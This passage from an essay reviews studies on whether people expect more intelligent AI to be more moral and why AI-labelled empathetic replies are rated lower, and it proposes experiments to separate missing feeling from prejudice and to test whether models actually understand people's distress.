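People also seem to expect an intelligent machine to be moral. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) reports nine studies with 3,895 participants. In one, 362 people read about either a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI. In both versions, the character started out unintelligent and became extremely intelligent after a scientific breakthrough. The study defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, and gave no hint that the character's goals had changed.

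Participants expected the breakthrough to improve moral competence, meaning knowing moral norms, predicting good and bad outcomes, and explaining moral judgments. This is reasonable, since an intelligent agent should be better at learning what people consider wrong. But they also expected it to increase moral motivation, such as the wish to help others and avoid harming them. They expected a bigger increase for OmegaAI (d = 1.07) than for Tom (d = 0.56).

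People who expect OmegaAI to become kinder as it becomes more intelligent seem to be making the mistake that the story of the genie warns against, since a more intelligent kidnapper would probably just get a larger ransom. However, Myers and Everett note that more capable models tend to agree more with human moral intuitions, which they attribute mostly to deliberate safety training. People may therefore be roughly right at present, but for the wrong reason, and a developer could still build a very capable model without that training.

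This doesn't mean people trust intelligent machines completely. In several of the studies, making the AI more intelligent did not make it seem less dangerous. People also rated humans higher than AI on moral motivation, so someone could think a clever chatbot cares more than a stupid one but less than a friend.

### Missing feeling or prejudice

There are two main explanations for why the AI label makes people feel less understood. One is that people want someone to share their feelings and care about them, and correctly think that the machine does neither. If Bailey is right that being humanely understood is valuable in itself, these people have lost something real. The other is that people are prejudiced against machines and would rate anything with an AI label lower. Ovsyannikova and colleagues mention both.

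Nobody in Rubin's experiments could have noticed a missing feeling in the words, because the words did not depend on whether they were labelled as human or AI. People must have inferred its absence from their beliefs about AI. The first explanation therefore holds only if those beliefs are true, which is likely for the models in these studies but unproven.

Ratings of feeling and caring fall more than ratings of understanding, which supports the first explanation. Someone who simply disliked machines would probably mark down all three about equally. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) found evidence more consistent with such a dislike. An AI label lowered ratings of empathy (d = 0.27) and reliability (d = 0.28) by about the same amount, even though advice can be reliable when its author feels nothing. Ratings fell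 just as much when the advice was attributed to a human working with an AI, although that human might have cared. But the label did not affect how easy the advice seemed to understand, so participants did not mark down everything. They may also have had good reasons to doubt that medical advice from an AI was reliable.

To separate the explanations, researchers could vary the author and the feeling independently. Participants would describe a painful experience, and everyone would get a reply from the same model with the same instructions. The researchers would tell four groups different things about its author:

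| What participants hear about the author | Expected rating if missing feeling matters | Expected rating if people are prejudiced against machines |
|---|---|---|
| A person who felt for them | High | High |
| A person who felt nothing | Low | High |
| A machine that felt for them | High | Low |
| A machine that felt nothing | Low | Low |

The second and third groups matter most, but both are hard to set up. A person who read about your brother's death and felt nothing sounds callous, and participants might rate her lower for that. It would be better to tell them that a volunteer wrote the reply last year for someone else with a similar loss and that the website has passed it on, so that her feelings were real but were not for the participant.

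Many participants wouldn't believe that a machine has feelings. The researchers could instead ask everyone beforehand how likely an AI is to have feelings, then check whether the AI label matters less to those who think it likely. They would have to account for people's general attitude to AI, because Festor and colleagues found that people who like AI give higher ratings overall.

The design would also have to account for effort. A person who writes to a stranger makes a tiny sacrifice, a few minutes of their time, that a machine doesn't make, and people may value the reply partly for that reason. In Wenger's studies, people rated replies higher when they thought the writer had made more effort, and in two of the four studies this link was clearly stronger for human writers. Researchers could tell some participants that the volunteer spent half an hour on the reply and others that she spent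 20 seconds. If the time mattered as much as the feeling, neither of the two main explanations would be complete.

### Feeling understood and being understood

These ratings measure what people believe about the author and what they value in a reply, not whether a model understands anyone. In the label experiments, the ratings changed depending on whether the researchers called GPT-4 a human or an AI, even though whatever it had grasped about a person's trouble stayed the same.

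The AI's advantage over human writers is also weak evidence of comprehension. When Yin and colleagues had outsiders examine the replies, they found that the AI was more disciplined about offering emotional support and avoided giving too much practical advice. These are good habits, but a person could learn them from brief written instructions. Their finding that the AI was better at detecting people's emotions is more relevant, but a model could correctly detect that the woman is grieving and angry without knowing what she is angry about.

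Suppose a woman writes to a model that her brother died looking for his daughter, and that he had two younger children. The model might reply that she must be very proud of him. Outside raters could find this compassionate, even though she is furious that he left the other two without a father. Researchers could test for such mistakes by asking people who write these messages to record privately what hurts most about their situation and what would have made it hurt less. The model would answer the same questions after seeing only the message. Researchers would score it on whether its answers matched theirs, regardless of how kindly it phrased them.
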